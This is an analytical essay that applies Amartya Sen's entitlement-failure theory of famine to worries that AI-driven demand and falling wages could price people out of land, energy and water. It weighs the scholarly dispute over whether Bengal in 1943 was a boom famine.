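# Entitlement failure as a model for gradual human disempowerment in AI-driven economies

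## What is an entitlement failure, and why do people apply the idea to AI?

People have starved in places where food was on sale. To explain famines, the economist Amartya Sen developed the idea of an entitlement failure, in which people cannot get enough to eat with what they own or can lawfully earn or claim. Some writers on artificial intelligence now fear a similar loss, in which AI-related demand pushes the prices of land, energy and water beyond what ordinary people can pay, although nobody means them harm.

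During the Irish famine of 1822, a member of the British Parliament thought it contradictory that people were reported to be dying for want of food while farmers complained of having too much. David Ricardo, an economist who also sat in Parliament, wrote a reply that he never delivered, which Sen's 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements* quotes at length. Ricardo explained that "there might be a glut of corn, and a starving people" because Irish wages followed the price of potatoes. When the potato crop failed, a laborer's wage was too small to buy grain, which cost more.

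Ricardo's laborer has an *endowment*, which is whatever a person owns, such as land, savings, tools and the ability to work. He turns his labor into food at an *exchange rate*, the amount of food a day's work will buy. He may also have a claim to a *transfer*, which is income or goods he receives without exchange, such as relief, a pension or a basic income. His *entitlement* is the set of all bundles of goods he could lawfully obtain by producing, trading, working or receiving transfers. An entitlement failure occurs when none of those bundles contains enough of some necessity.

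The laborer's family can go hungry without a harvest failing. Suppose he earns 10 coins a day, grain costs 2 coins a kilo and the family needs 3 kilos a day. His wage buys 5 kilos, which is more than enough. If the price of grain rises to 4 coins and his wage stays the same, a day's work buys only 2.5 kilos, and the family goes hungry even though the market is full of grain. The same thing happens if grain stays at 2 coins and his wage drops to 5, or if he can find work only every other day.

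In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) uses "entitlement" only for what people can get, though in ordinary speech the word suggests what they deserve. He contrasts this descriptive use with the philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which concerns the justice of property rights. A landlord's large entitlement and a beggar's tiny one are both facts about the law and the market. Calling them entitlements doesn't morally endorse either, and Sen himself writes that "famine deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance."

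The concept still depends on the law. Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, reads "legal" broadly enough to include custom, but excludes looted food, and also charity, because nobody has a legal claim to it. So if machines or their owners seized farmland by force, the result might be a catastrophe, but not an entitlement failure. People who lived on the goodwill of a few rich AI companies, however, would already have suffered an entitlement failure, even if they had plenty to eat.

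### Where the idea came from and what it opposed

Sen set out the approach in two papers, *Famines as Failures of Exchange Entitlements* (1976) and *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977), and then in a book, *Poverty and Famines*, which he wrote for the International Labour Organisation. He was challenging the habit of explaining famine by a *food availability decline*, a fall in the amount of food per person in a place. His article *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981) summarises the empirical claim that famines often occur without any significant fall in food supply per head. Among the book's cases, Sen found that food per head had dropped in the Sahel famines of the early 1970s but not significantly in Bengal in 1943 (the case critics have disputed most), Ethiopia in 1973 or Bangladesh in 1974. *Hunger and Entitlements* (1987) points out that the Bangladesh famine came in a year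 of peak food availability.

Osmani argues that food shortages can cause famines under Sen's theory, and that Sen's early wording is partly to blame for the belief that they cannot. In his 1977 paper, Sen wrote of failures of "exchange entitlement" and left out people who starve because they have lost their assets or because the crop they meant to eat has failed. This made entitlement failure and food shortage look like rival explanations. His 1981 book included those cases, so a peasant family whose own harvest fails also suffers an entitlement failure, and a food shortage is one of many possible causes of such failures. On Osmani's reading, Sen rejected the practice of trying to understand every famine by looking at the total amount of food. That total cannot explain a famine that happens without a shortage, and even in a real shortage it cannot explain why landless laborers die and their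 employers do not.

Bowbrick (2022), a hostile critic of Sen, doubts in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)* that any significant number of economists ever held the view Sen attacked. That may be right about economists, but Sen was also criticizing governments. He used the term "Malthusian optimism" for the belief that there is no food problem as long as output grows as fast as population, and argued that this belief had contributed to millions of deaths by delaying relief. An economy full of capable AI would encourage the same complacency. Output per head could rise very fast, but that figure would not show who could still afford a place to live.

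Under the broader definition, every kind of mass starvation counts as entitlement failure, so "entitlement failure caused this famine" is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. Gasper (1993), reviewing attempts to apply the approach to subjects such as gender and the environment, describes it as a general frame and not a detailed explanatory model. Similarly, calling some future deprivation in an AI-driven economy an entitlement failure only names it, and anyone who thinks it will happen still has to say what would cause it.

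### The claim about AI, in five links

Sen's concept of the *boom famine*, his term for a famine in a growing economy, bears most directly on AI. If the food supply stays the same while some groups grow richer and buy more food, the price rises, and people whose incomes have not grown can no longer buy enough. Nobody has to hoard or plot for this to happen. The worry about AI is roughly the same, with companies that earn large revenues from AI in place of the newly rich, and land or electricity in place of food.

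That worry is part of a larger argument about *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step. Disempowerment is *relative* if the human share of economic power shrinks while people stay well off, and *absolute* if people can no longer meet their basic needs.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an analogy in which humans play the part of the AIs and monkeys the part of the humans. The monkeys have human advocates, and some of them even own index funds. But companies and the government keep bidding or taxing huge sums for forest land, and in the end even the monkeys with investments have to sell, "and then go broke from rent." The analogy is deliberately bleak, and its author concedes that it has many moving parts. Spelled out for humans, the argument needs five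 things to be true:

1. Demand linked to AI for some resource grows.
2. The supply of that resource does not keep up.
3. Its price rises.
4. Human incomes do not rise to match.
5. No transfer or rule fills the gap.

If any one of these links fails, people do not get outbid. New power stations would break link 2, and a pension that rises with the price of necessities would break link 5. The argument is strongest for inputs that investment cannot expand, such as land, which economists call *fixed factors*.

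Links 1 to 3, which take the argument from demand to price, can look automatic. They are not, as a model by Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows. Song's economy has a good that automation makes ever cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and an all-purpose good that people can either consume or use up in making the automated one. When everyone values land and the all-purpose good in the same proportion, the total rent on land obeys a simple equation:

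rent on land = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Here M is the total stock of the all-purpose good, qX is total spending on the automated good, and β/γ measures how much people care about land relative to the all-purpose good. Automation therefore raises land rents only if total spending on the automated good falls, because people then use the freed resources to compete for land. If the price of AI services halves and people use three times as much of them, spending rises by half and land rents fall. Song concludes that AI does not necessarily make land more expensive.

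This is a useful corrective, but it covers only part of the worry. In Song's model, the only bidders for land are consumers with money to spare. The automated sector uses no land, so the model leaves out competition for land between data centers and farmers. Song also keeps the labor market in the background, so the model does not cover link 4 (incomes). And nobody in the model needs a minimum amount of land, so a person's share can shrink indefinitely without causing an entitlement failure in Sen's sense.

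The model is more helpful for explaining how land is divided among people. Once consumption of the automated good has settled, the share of land each person gets is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of purchasing power from other sources. A landowner gains from the rent that hurts a tenant, so the same rise in prices can affect two people with the same wage very differently. Sen similarly found that a sharecropper, paid in grain, could cope with a jump in food prices better than a laborer on a fixed money wage.

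Link 4 is a problem because, according to Sen, the ability to work is about the only substantial asset that most people have. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett argues that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in all labor tasks, could push wages below what a person needs to live. He grants that two centuries of automation have instead brought higher average wages. If he is right about the future, links 1 to 3 become unnecessary, because a worker whose wage has collapsed can lose access to food even if food prices haven't risen.

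Sen's work gives some reassurance about the remaining link, link 5. He argued that rich countries avoid famine because of social security, not because people there are rich on average. He thought unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 was high enough to have caused widespread starvation without it. If so, transfers have already protected large numbers of people whose labor nobody would buy, but in economies where most adults still had wages that governments could tax. The economist Basu (2026), writing in the newspaper *Addis Fortune*, expects AI to threaten the livelihoods of billions and doubts that even a universal basic income would be enough. He wants a limit on the share of the world's wealth that any person or small group can hold.

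Neither Basu's column nor Song's survey of earlier research mentions Sen, and explicit attempts to apply his framework to AI are scarce. The nearest is a short website entry, You On AI Field Guide's *The Entitlement Approach*, which draws an "AI parallel" in which capability is abundant but entitlement failures keep many people from benefiting. That parallel concerns who shares in what AI offers, rather than people losing land or power they have now because someone else can pay more. The comparison with famine thus joins two literatures that rarely cite each other, and it has received much less criticism than Sen's account of famine.

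### Paying more, losing influence and losing access

Discussions of AI and scarcity tend to run together three outcomes that call for different evidence.

People can pay more for a necessity without suffering an entitlement failure. A household that gives up restaurant meals to cover a one-fifth rise in its electricity bill is worse off, but it can still afford a bundle that includes enough electricity. Higher bills are evidence for link 3 (the price rises). The same increase could push a household that was already choosing between heating and food into entitlement failure, so the average bill is weak evidence of whether such failures are occurring.

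People can also lose influence while they grow richer. Suppose they receive 60 percent of all income in an economy of size 100, and later 5 percent in an economy of size 5,000. Their income has risen from 60 to 250, about four times as much, but their share of all income is a twelfth of what it was. This is relative disempowerment. Whether it becomes absolute depends on the exchange rate between their income and necessities. If housing costs ten times as much as before, 250 buys only as much housing as 25 used to, which is less than half of what they could once afford.

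Sen's concept describes people losing access to a necessity, which can happen with hardly any change in prices. Alongside boom famines, Sen described *slump famines*, in which incomes collapse and the victims drop out of the market without pushing prices up. In the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973, drought ruined people's livelihoods, yet food prices in the provincial capital, Dessie, seem to have been much the same in the middle of the famine as outside the stricken area. Someone watching only grain prices there could have missed the famine. Watching only electricity or land prices could likewise hide the damage from AI if it came through wages.

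Still, influence and access are connected through link 5 (transfers and rules). Sen thought newspapers and opposition parties did much to prevent famines because they forced governments to respond to early reports of hunger. People who are well fed but can no longer make a government respond keep their transfers only as long as somebody else chooses to pay them.

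## How can people lose access to something that is still for sale?

Sen turned the idea of an entitlement into a test of whether a person must starve. He explained the test in words in the main text of *Poverty and Famines* and in symbols in an appendix. The symbolic version shows where other people's spending enters a household's budget and who is safe from the effects of that spending.

### Sen's test for starvation

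Let x be a person's endowment, written as a list of quantities with one entry for every good, including the person's own labor. Let p be the matching list of prices. Multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results gives p·x, the market value of everything the person owns. Someone who can trade freely at these prices can get any bundle y that costs no more than that:

E(x) = the set of all bundles y for which p·y ≤ p·x

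Sen calls the rule E the *exchange entitlement mapping*. It turns each possible endowment into an entitlement. Now let F be the set of all bundles that contain enough food. Some endowments are so poor that E(x) and F have no bundle in common, and these endowments make up the *starvation set*, S. If m is the lowest cost of enough food at current prices, then x lies in S, and the person must starve unless charity or theft intervenes, when

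p·x < m

The laborer who earns 10 coins a day and needs 3 kilos of grain at 2 coins a kilo is safe, because his p·x is 10 and his m is 6. An illness that halved his capacity for work would cut p·x to 5 and put him in S through a loss of endowment. Peasants more often lose land or animals, which also makes it harder to borrow, because lenders want security. A worse exchange rate raises m instead. If grain rose to 4 coins a kilo, the laborer's m would be 12, more than his p·x. If he lost his job, his labor would stay in x but earn nothing.

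The laborer can also lose access to grain by losing a transfer, such as unemployment benefit. Sen treats this benefit as a second, lower price for labor, which applies when nobody will hire the person. A benefit of 6 coins a day is just enough to keep the laborer out of S. If the government cuts it to 5, he starves, even though wages and the price and supply of grain have not changed.

A rise in the price of grain cannot starve a farmer who harvests 3 kilos a day for himself. Sen calls this *trade-independent security*, the ability to get enough food from one's own resources without trading. In standard models of how all markets balance at once, economists typically assumed that everyone had this security, as Tjalling Koopmans spelled out in 1957. Sen objected that most people do not. Even a factory owner would go hungry without trade unless he kept a large stock of food. Sen thought economies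 were most vulnerable after a large class of wage laborers had appeared but before the state had set up social security.

### Growers and sellers

When a family's own crop fails and it has nothing else to live on, Sen speaks of a *direct entitlement failure*. People who sell labor or goods and can no longer buy enough food with the proceeds suffer a *trade entitlement failure*. For someone with a single thing to sell, the most food he can get is

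q × (price of what he sells ÷ price of food)

where q is the quantity he sells. A basket-maker can therefore go hungry because he runs out of reeds, because customers stop buying baskets, or because grain becomes dearer. Only the last of these would show up in the grain market. Some people are open to both kinds of failure. Ethiopian herders eat what their animals produce, but they also sell animals for grain, which gives them more calories than they give up.

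The distinction matters for relief. A peasant whose crop fails when his neighbors' crops don't may starve beside a well-supplied market. Shipping in more grain for sale won't help him, because he has nothing to buy it with. Fears about AI mostly concern trade failures, since few people in rich countries grow their own food or generate all their own power.

### A boom in town and a fixed supply of food

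Suppose fifty laborers and fifty town workers each spend 1 coin a day on food, and sellers bring 100 rations to market each day. The price settles at 1 coin per ration, and everyone gets 1 ration. Then a boom leads the town workers to triple their spending on food. Total spending rises to 200 coins, the price doubles to 2, and a laborer's coin buys half a ration. If a person needs at least 0.8 rations, all fifty laborers have suffered an entitlement failure, even though the market still holds 100 rations and everyone together needs only 80. All the town workers did was buy more food, and they now get 1.5 rations each.

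The table changes one feature of the boom at a time.

| Case | Coins spent | Rations for sale | Price | Each laborer gets | Each town worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boom | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Boom, supply up by 50 percent | 200 | 150 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Boom, supply up by 60 percent | 200 | 160 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Boom, each laborer grows 0.4 of the 100 rations | 200 | 80 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
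| Boom, 0.6 coin per laborer, taxed from town workers | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Boom, 1 coin per laborer, in new money | 250 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Boom, town workers spend a quarter of their extra income on food | 125 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

More food helps, but slowly, because three-quarters of every extra ration goes to the town. Even with 50% more food than before the boom, the laborers are still below the minimum.

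Owning some of the food works better. A laborer with a small plot eats his own 0.4 ration and buys another 0.4, even though the market price is higher than in the plain boom. He would eat the same amount if he sold his crop and bought food back, because he would receive the same high price that he pays. He still eats less than he would have before the boom, when the same plot would have left him with 1.2 rations.

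Transfers work too, but the amount needed depends on where the money comes from. If it comes from a tax on town workers, total spending stays at 200 coins and 0.6 coin per laborer is enough. New money raises total spending and pushes up the price, so each laborer needs a full coin. The economist Thomas Malthus described a similar effect in 1800, when he blamed relief payments to the poor for much of the rise in England's corn price. He also thought the payments had saved many lives, since they raised the price by letting the poor keep buying corn.

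Sen turned Malthus's argument into a model in which the poor spend all their income on corn and the rich spend only part of theirs. Moving money from rich to poor then raises total spending on corn, and so its price, even without new money. Transfers also can't make up for a shortage of food, however large the budget. If the market held only 75 rations for all hundred people, an equal division would give each person 0.75 of a ration, leaving everyone short.

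The example makes the strong assumption that town workers spend all their extra income on food. People whose pay triples do not usually eat three times as much. If the town workers spend a fraction c of their 2 extra coins on food, the price is 1 + c and a laborer gets 1/(1 + c) rations, which is at least 0.8 as long as c is at most a quarter. Appetite limits what people eat, but they can still feed grain to livestock or store it in the hope of a higher price. Appetite does not limit how much electricity a company buys for its computers, so the assumption may be less far-fetched for electricity.

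The example also freezes the laborers' pay. If the boom raised it to 2 coins, they would get 0.8 ration each without any transfer.

Sen's appendix contains a fuller model of a boom, built to capture one aspect of the Bengal famine of 1943. It has five groups and represents the boom as a larger guaranteed food ration for urban workers, which raises grain prices. Landlords gain and rural laborers lose, because the money wages landlords pay them are now worth less grain. Peasants who eat their own crop are unaffected. Village craftsmen and barbers also lose, because the money that laborers spend on their services now buys less grain. Sen calls this knock-on effect *derived destitution*, and he thought it would be worse in a real famine, when laborers give up haircuts and sandals to buy food.

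### Hunger with falling prices

A slump can starve the same fifty laborers without any rise in prices. If everyone again starts out spending 1 coin and the laborers' earnings then fall by half, total spending drops to 75 coins and the price of a ration to 0.75. Food is a quarter cheaper, yet each laborer gets only two-thirds of a ration, while each town worker gets a third more than before.

Now suppose that rations still sell for 1 coin in the next district. Traders will send food there until the local price returns to 1. By then, 25 rations will have left and each laborer will be down to half a ration. Traders respond to what buyers can pay, so hungry people without money don't attract food. For this reason, Sen did not find it extraordinary that food could leave a famine area, as happened on a small scale in Wollo in 1973. Food per head in the district would have fallen by a quarter, and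 an observer might mistake this result of the laborers' poverty for its cause.

In the boom, grain imported for sale would help the laborers by lowering the price. In the slump, that grain would leave the district with the rest, so the laborers would need work, money or free food instead. Osmani points out that even when a famine comes entirely from a change in distribution, importing food and giving it to the hungry may be easier than reversing that change.

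### Objections to the framework

Sen conceded four limits to his entitlement approach. Property claims can be unclear, people sometimes take food unlawfully, some people eat less than they could afford, and many famine victims die of disease rather than hunger. Twenty years later, in *Sen's Entitlement Approach*, Devereux (2001) judged these limits more damaging than Sen had. He concluded that the approach focuses too much on individuals and emphasizes the economics of famine over its social and political causes.

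Unlawful seizure is the clearest gap in the entitlement approach. Sen cites an account of the 1925 famine in the Chinese region of Szechwan, where one army carried off grain on stolen animals and the army that replaced it took what was left. If someone had counted only what the villagers could lawfully obtain, they would have concluded that the villagers had enough to eat. Sen thought such cases were unusual, because most recent famines had struck orderly societies where the law protected food shops from hungry people. Devereux replies that most contemporary famines occur in complex emergencies, in which people break the rules of ownership.

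One such emergency was the 1998 famine in Bahr al-Ghazal, in Sudan. According to *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity* (Daoud, 2017), government forces deliberately destroyed farming resources there, while the country as a whole seems to have had enough food. This can be described as a loss of endowments, but that description omits the fact that government forces caused the loss. The objection has less force against the fear that people will lose access to necessities through lawful purchases, though it still applies if those who grow rich can also rewrite the law.

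When a family's claim to land rests on custom, or several parties claim the same field, nobody can say exactly what belongs in the endowment x. Sen dealt with this by sorting endowments into those that certainly lead to starvation, those that certainly do not, and a doubtful group in between. This works well enough when wages or prices change a lot. It is less helpful when the ownership dispute itself determines who eats, which is why Devereux wants more attention to institutions outside the market.

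Alex de Waal, who studied famines in Sudan, observed that people often go hungry rather than sell assets they will need afterwards. By Sen's test they have not suffered an entitlement failure, since they could sell the assets and eat. Osmani replies by applying the test to several periods at once. Suppose a family can sell its only ox and eat this season, or keep the ox and plow for the next. If no plan feeds the family in both seasons, it has suffered an entitlement failure, whichever season it chooses to go hungry.

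This repairs the logic but makes the test harder to apply, because an observer has to know what the family can expect from future prices and harvests. The same difficulty arises with a household that leaves its heating off to keep up with the mortgage. De Waal also found that death rates in famines had little to do with how much food people had lost. Osmani concedes that Sen's approach is meant to explain why a famine began, and that it cannot explain who dies once disease and migration become the main factors.

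Another objection matters more for a gradual loss of access. Rangasami, a historian of Indian famine policy, argued that famine is a long process of impoverishment and that Sen looked only at its last stage. Osmani replies that the winner of a race is whoever reaches the tape first, but explaining the win requires looking at the training and pacing. This is a fair defense of the definition, but a yes-or-no test gives no warning. The ratio of p·x to m would, since it can shrink for years before it falls below 1. For the laborer at the start of this section, the ratio is about 1.7, and an increase in the price of grain from 2 coins to 3 would lower it to 1.1 without making him miss a meal.

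Some economists have said that none of this is new. Srinivasan, a friendly critic by Osmani's account, called the entitlement approach "a fancy name for elementary ideas fairly well understood by economists." Mitra, an unfriendly critic, thought our great-grandmothers already knew it. Endowments do resemble the distribution of property, and the mapping E resembles the terms on which people trade. Rangasami found much the same thinking in the famine relief rules that British officials drew up in late nineteenth-century India, under which administrators were to watch prices and wages as well as harvests.

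Osmani accepts most of this, but credits Sen with starting from the people who cannot get food and working back to the cause. Colonial officials, he argues, always started from a failed harvest and so could not recognize a famine that had another cause. Koopmans's assumption that everyone can survive without trading also counts in Sen's favor. Economists may well have understood the components, but a model with that assumption cannot represent people who starve because prices change.

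### Extending the test to water, land and energy

The algebra also works for essentials other than food. Sen notes that F can include them, so one could define F as the set of bundles with enough food, water, heat and shelter, and m as the cost of the cheapest such bundle. The minimum is harder to choose for these than for food, of which bodies need a fairly definite amount. The electricity a household needs, for example, depends on its climate, its insulation and what else it can burn. Where officials allocate water by permit, the mapping E has to describe their rules as well as prices.

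Daoud proposes that scarcity of any kind has three possible direct causes: requirements rise, entitlements shrink, or the available quantity falls. These can occur alone or together, which gives seven combinations. He adds in a footnote that if people always go without through a loss of entitlement, as Osmani holds, only the four combinations that include such a loss remain. Four seems the better count if one keeps Sen's definitions, under which even a drought starves people by changing what they can grow or buy.

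Daoud adds rising requirements, an idea taken from Malthus's account of population growth. In the ration example, suppose that instead of a boom in town, 25 more laborers arrive with 1 coin each. With 125 coins buying 100 rations, the price is 1.25 and everyone gets 0.8 of a ration. One more arrival would push everyone below the minimum, and there would no longer be enough food however people divided it. In the boom, only the laborers went short, even though there was enough food for everyone, which Daoud calls *quasi-scarcity*. Food per head falls whether requirements rise or supply falls, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. Daoud thinks the difference matters for policy, since family planning might address the first and aid or better technology the second.

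He suggests using the scheme for water, land, housing and energy, and hypothesizes that groups with insecure access to food also tend to have insecure access to water, even where there is enough water overall. He does not test this, and works through only one case in detail, the Bengal famine.

When the scheme is applied to AI, it is unclear whether a company's consumption counts as a requirement, a problem that does not arise with famines. Daoud's requirements are the sum of human needs and wants. A data center that uses water for cooling has no needs of its own, although people may want the services it provides. An analyst who counts its water use as a requirement will tend to see a general shortage, whereas one who treats the company as another buyer will see households losing out to a competitor. Sen's test leaves less room for choice because F lists only what a person must have. A company's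 demand can therefore push someone into S only by changing the prices they face, their chances of earning a living or the rules about who gets the water.

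## Was the Bengal famine of 1943 a case of people being outbid?

Sen's main example of a boom famine is Bengal in 1943, so the comparison between famine and AI depends more on that case than on any other. If the province had enough rice for everyone and well-paid war workers bid it away from farm laborers, then rising demand can cause a famine without a shortage. But if Bengal was short of rice, the bidding may only have determined who went hungry.

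### The famine and its victims

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people, in what is now Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that 1.5 million people died. Sen applied the Commission's method and got about 3 million, and other estimates range from 0.8 million to 3.8 million. Cholera, malaria and smallpox spread through the starving districts and kept killing people well into 1944.

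Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942, which ended rice imports from Burma and left Bengal close to the front line. In October a cyclone hit the coastal west, followed by heavy rain and a fungal disease just before the *aman*, the winter harvest that supplied almost three-quarters of Bengal's rice. The wholesale price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilos) in Calcutta rose from 7 rupees in December 1941 to 10 in September 1942 and 37 by August 1943. District officers reported "deaths in streets" in June, and starvation peaked that summer and autumn. The price fell after a record winter harvest at the end of the year.

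The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues surveyed Bengal's villages after the famine. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 percent of fishing families and 4.6 percent of farm laborers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3 percent of peasants and sharecroppers. Another survey came closer to counting deaths: in five villages in Faridpur district, 40 percent of laborers' families disappeared during 1943 ("wiped off," in the survey's phrase), compared with 6 percent of cultivators' families. Bowbrick objects in *Professor Sen's explanations examined* that Sen used Mahalanobis's raw figures, although the survey had sampled some groups more heavily than others. That may affect the exact rates, but in the Faridpur survey, too, laborers fared much worse than people who grew their own rice.

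### Sen's case: enough rice, too little pay

To estimate how much food Bengal had in 1943, Sen added the winter crop from the end of 1942 to the spring and autumn crops of 1943 and to net imports. The total was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 percent above 1941, when there was no famine. He then adjusted for wheat, unrecorded trade and population growth, and where he had to guess, he chose assumptions unfavorable to his own conclusion. He still found that food per head was 9 percent higher than in 1941. Much of the imported grain arrived only in the last months of 1943, too late for many people, but even without those late imports, food per head was about 7 percent higher than in 1941.

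Meanwhile, the amount of rice that laborers could buy with their wages had collapsed. Sen found wage records in the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district and compared them with local rice prices. In the table, December 1941 equals 100.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
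| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

By May 1943 a day's work bought less than a quarter as much rice as it had 17 months earlier, even though the wage had risen by a third. Other people who had to buy their rice did no better. The price of a haircut, for example, bought less than a fifth as much rice as before. These records come from one locality in a part of Bengal that the famine hit less hard than the east, where prices later rose much higher.

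Sen thought the price rises of 1942 came mainly from demand. The government was building military and civil works on a scale Bengal had never seen, and it paid for the war largely by printing money. Britain had promised to repay more than half of India's war spending later, and in the meantime India's central bank could issue notes against the debt. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food, but farm laborers mostly did not, except near the construction sites.

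Sen also attributes the 1943 famine partly to hoarding. The price of rice had more than doubled within a year, while interest on loans in Calcutta was about 7 percent, so anyone who held on to rice could expect to profit. He argues that farmers and traders held back so much of the winter crop that a moderate shortfall in the harvest became an exceptional shortfall in what reached the market.

The timing of the price rises partly supports the demand explanation. Rice in Calcutta was already 40 percent more expensive by mid-September 1942, a month before the cyclone, in a year when supply was exceptionally high by Sen's estimate. A bad harvest cannot explain that increase, although the loss of Burmese rice and the fear of invasion might explain part of it. But 27 rupees of the 30-rupee rise in the price of a maund between December 1941 and August 1943 came after the cyclone.

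### Could anyone have eaten that much rice?

Bowbrick's best argument against the outbidding explanation is that the buyers could not have eaten enough extra grain to cause the famine. Bowbrick calculates that if a tenth of Bengal's people had increased their daily grain from 14 ounces to 17, total demand would have grown by only 1.8 percent. For a million well-paid employees to have caused the famine by eating more, each would have had to eat about six times the normal amount. Even if everyone in greater Calcutta had eaten more, some six million people would have had to eat twice as much as usual.

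The size of the problem depends on how many people went hungry and how many others could have eaten their share. If 10 million Bengalis lost half their food while the province's total stayed the same, other people must have eaten, stored or wasted the normal rations of five million. A million workers could have consumed that much only by eating six times their usual amount, while the other 50 million Bengalis could have done it by eating a tenth more each. But Bengal did not have 50 million people eating better than before. Anthropologists at Calcutta University thought at the time that the famine had affected more than two-thirds of the population.

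The missing rice did not go to Calcutta either. Bowbrick states that the city's consumption fell by 12 to 45 percent. His own table of grain arrivals is less clear-cut and is consistent with anything from a third below normal to a sixth above, depending on the city's population and how far the grain spread into its suburbs. Even at the top of that range, Calcutta received only about 73,000 tons more than usual, less than 1 percent of the grain available in Bengal.

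According to Bowbrick, Sen answered that these sums ignored workers' families, and Bowbrick replied that he had counted them. In a 2011 exchange of letters with Tauger in the *New York Review of Books*, Sen wrote that supply had fallen only a little but was well short of demand, because demand had risen so much. That is a fair account of why the price rose, but it does not answer Bowbrick's objection. People can spend five times as many rupees on rice without eating any more of it, and any rice that the poor lost must have gone somewhere.

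Bowbrick adds that the cyclone also struck part of neighboring Orissa, which had a famine too, without Bengal's war boom.

All this weakens the claim that higher incomes caused the famine on their own much more than the claim that they made a shortage worse. When there isn't enough rice, people will pay very high prices to get some, so a little extra buying can raise the price a lot. Bowbrick makes a similar point about hoarding, that even a small amount could have affected prices if there was a serious shortage. Whether higher incomes could have had this effect therefore depends on how much rice Bengal had.

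### How good were the crop figures?

The historian Mark Tauger thinks the winter crop of 1942 failed badly because of a fungal disease called brown spot. In an exchange with Sen, he cited records from two rice research stations hundreds of miles apart. None of the 15 winter varieties grown there could resist the disease, and yields often dropped to a tenth of the previous year's. Sen replied that two stations could not represent a province of 27 districts. He is right that they cannot give a total for Bengal, but losses on that scale at both stations make it unlikely that the harvest was merely mediocre.

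Tauger and Sen also disagreed about whether Sen's figures were harvest data. Tauger said that they were mostly forecasts. Sen answered that he had used a table in which the Famine Inquiry Commission had corrected the forecasts. Tauger replied that the Commission had corrected the area under rice but kept the forecast yield per acre. Tauger seems to have the stronger case on this narrow point, because the passage that Sen quotes in his defense describes officials judging each year's yield as a proportion of a "normal" one rather than measuring it.

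Sen's stronger reply is that the Commission knew about the cyclone and the disease when it wrote its report in 1945, and still judged that the winter crop that supplied 1943 had failed less badly than the one that supplied 1941. It also noted that earlier failures had raised prices only slightly.

The comparison with 1941 may be unreliable. *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper* (Bowbrick, 2026), a recent attack on Sen, quotes Mahalanobis's observation that the official estimates had often been much too low. The estimate for the 1940–41 crop was almost 27 percent below the ten-year average, "and yet nothing untoward had happened." Mahalanobis thought officials had heard so many false alarms that they ignored a real one. If the 1941 figure was too low, Sen compared the famine year with a year whose harvest only looked bad. But Mahalanobis inferred the error partly from the absence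 of a famine, and Sen and his critics disagree about whether a poor harvest must lead to one.

Sen's 9 percent advantage disappears if officials overestimated the winter crop by about 12 percent in 1942 and got 1941 right, because that crop made up almost three-quarters of the rice. Bowbrick also notes, in *Professor Sen's version*, that nobody seems to have checked the forecasts against anything else. But he goes too far when he suggests that the true supply may have been less than half of Sen's figure. Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, calculates that a normal crop of 9 million tons gave the equivalent of less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man. Living on half of that for a year would surely have killed far more than 3 million people.

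Rice left over from earlier harvests could have made up for a poor crop, but nobody knows how much there was. The Commission guessed that Bengal began 1943 with about six weeks' supply and blamed the famine partly on this small reserve. One of its members objected that there were no data on stocks, and suspected that any true surplus had disappeared years before. Sen concluded that stocks were unlikely to have collapsed, because the average supply over 1942 and 1943 was the highest two-year average in his series. His inference is reasonable, but it relies on the same crop figures.

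Drought did not reduce the harvest. Ó Gráda, an economic historian, reports above-average rain across much of west Bengal in the autumn of 1942. The crop could still have failed, since wet weather helps the fungus spread. But rainfall was exceptionally high at only six of 91 weather stations, and Ó Gráda places the disease mainly in the west. Both points fit poorly with Tauger's belief that conditions favored the disease uniformly across Bengal.

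The location of the deaths fits Sen's account better. Crop losses were heaviest in the west, where official forecasts put the winter harvest in several districts at less than half of the previous year's. Yet Ó Gráda finds that nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east, which normally had to buy rice from elsewhere and was receiving little by the second half of 1943. In his statistical comparison of 24 districts, the fall in farm output did not explain where most people died. Ó Gráda takes this as partial support for Sen's approach, although the crop data are so poor that the test may have missed a real link.

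### The search for hidden rice

If Bengal had plenty of rice and most people weren't eating it, someone must have been storing it. For much of 1943, officials believed this was happening and searched for the rice. In June, the provincial government sent local committees and 30,000 temporary workers to count stocks in the countryside. In August, 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and the neighboring city of Howrah, visiting about 250,000 homes and businesses in two days.

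The searches for hoarded stocks found very little. Ó Gráda cites a confidential government memorandum that put stocks in the districts at a little over 300,000 tons, about 3 percent of Sen's figure for the year's supply, and reported that hardly any of it was surplus. The Calcutta search turned up practically no illegal stocks. Hoarders of other goods were easy enough to catch, but only 43 of July's 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering concerned rice.

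Prices also suggest that there were no large hoards of rice. Anyone holding one would have rushed to sell when the next good harvest came in, and the price should have crashed. Ó Gráda finds a smaller fall. By early 1944 rice cost about as much relative to other goods as it had two years before.

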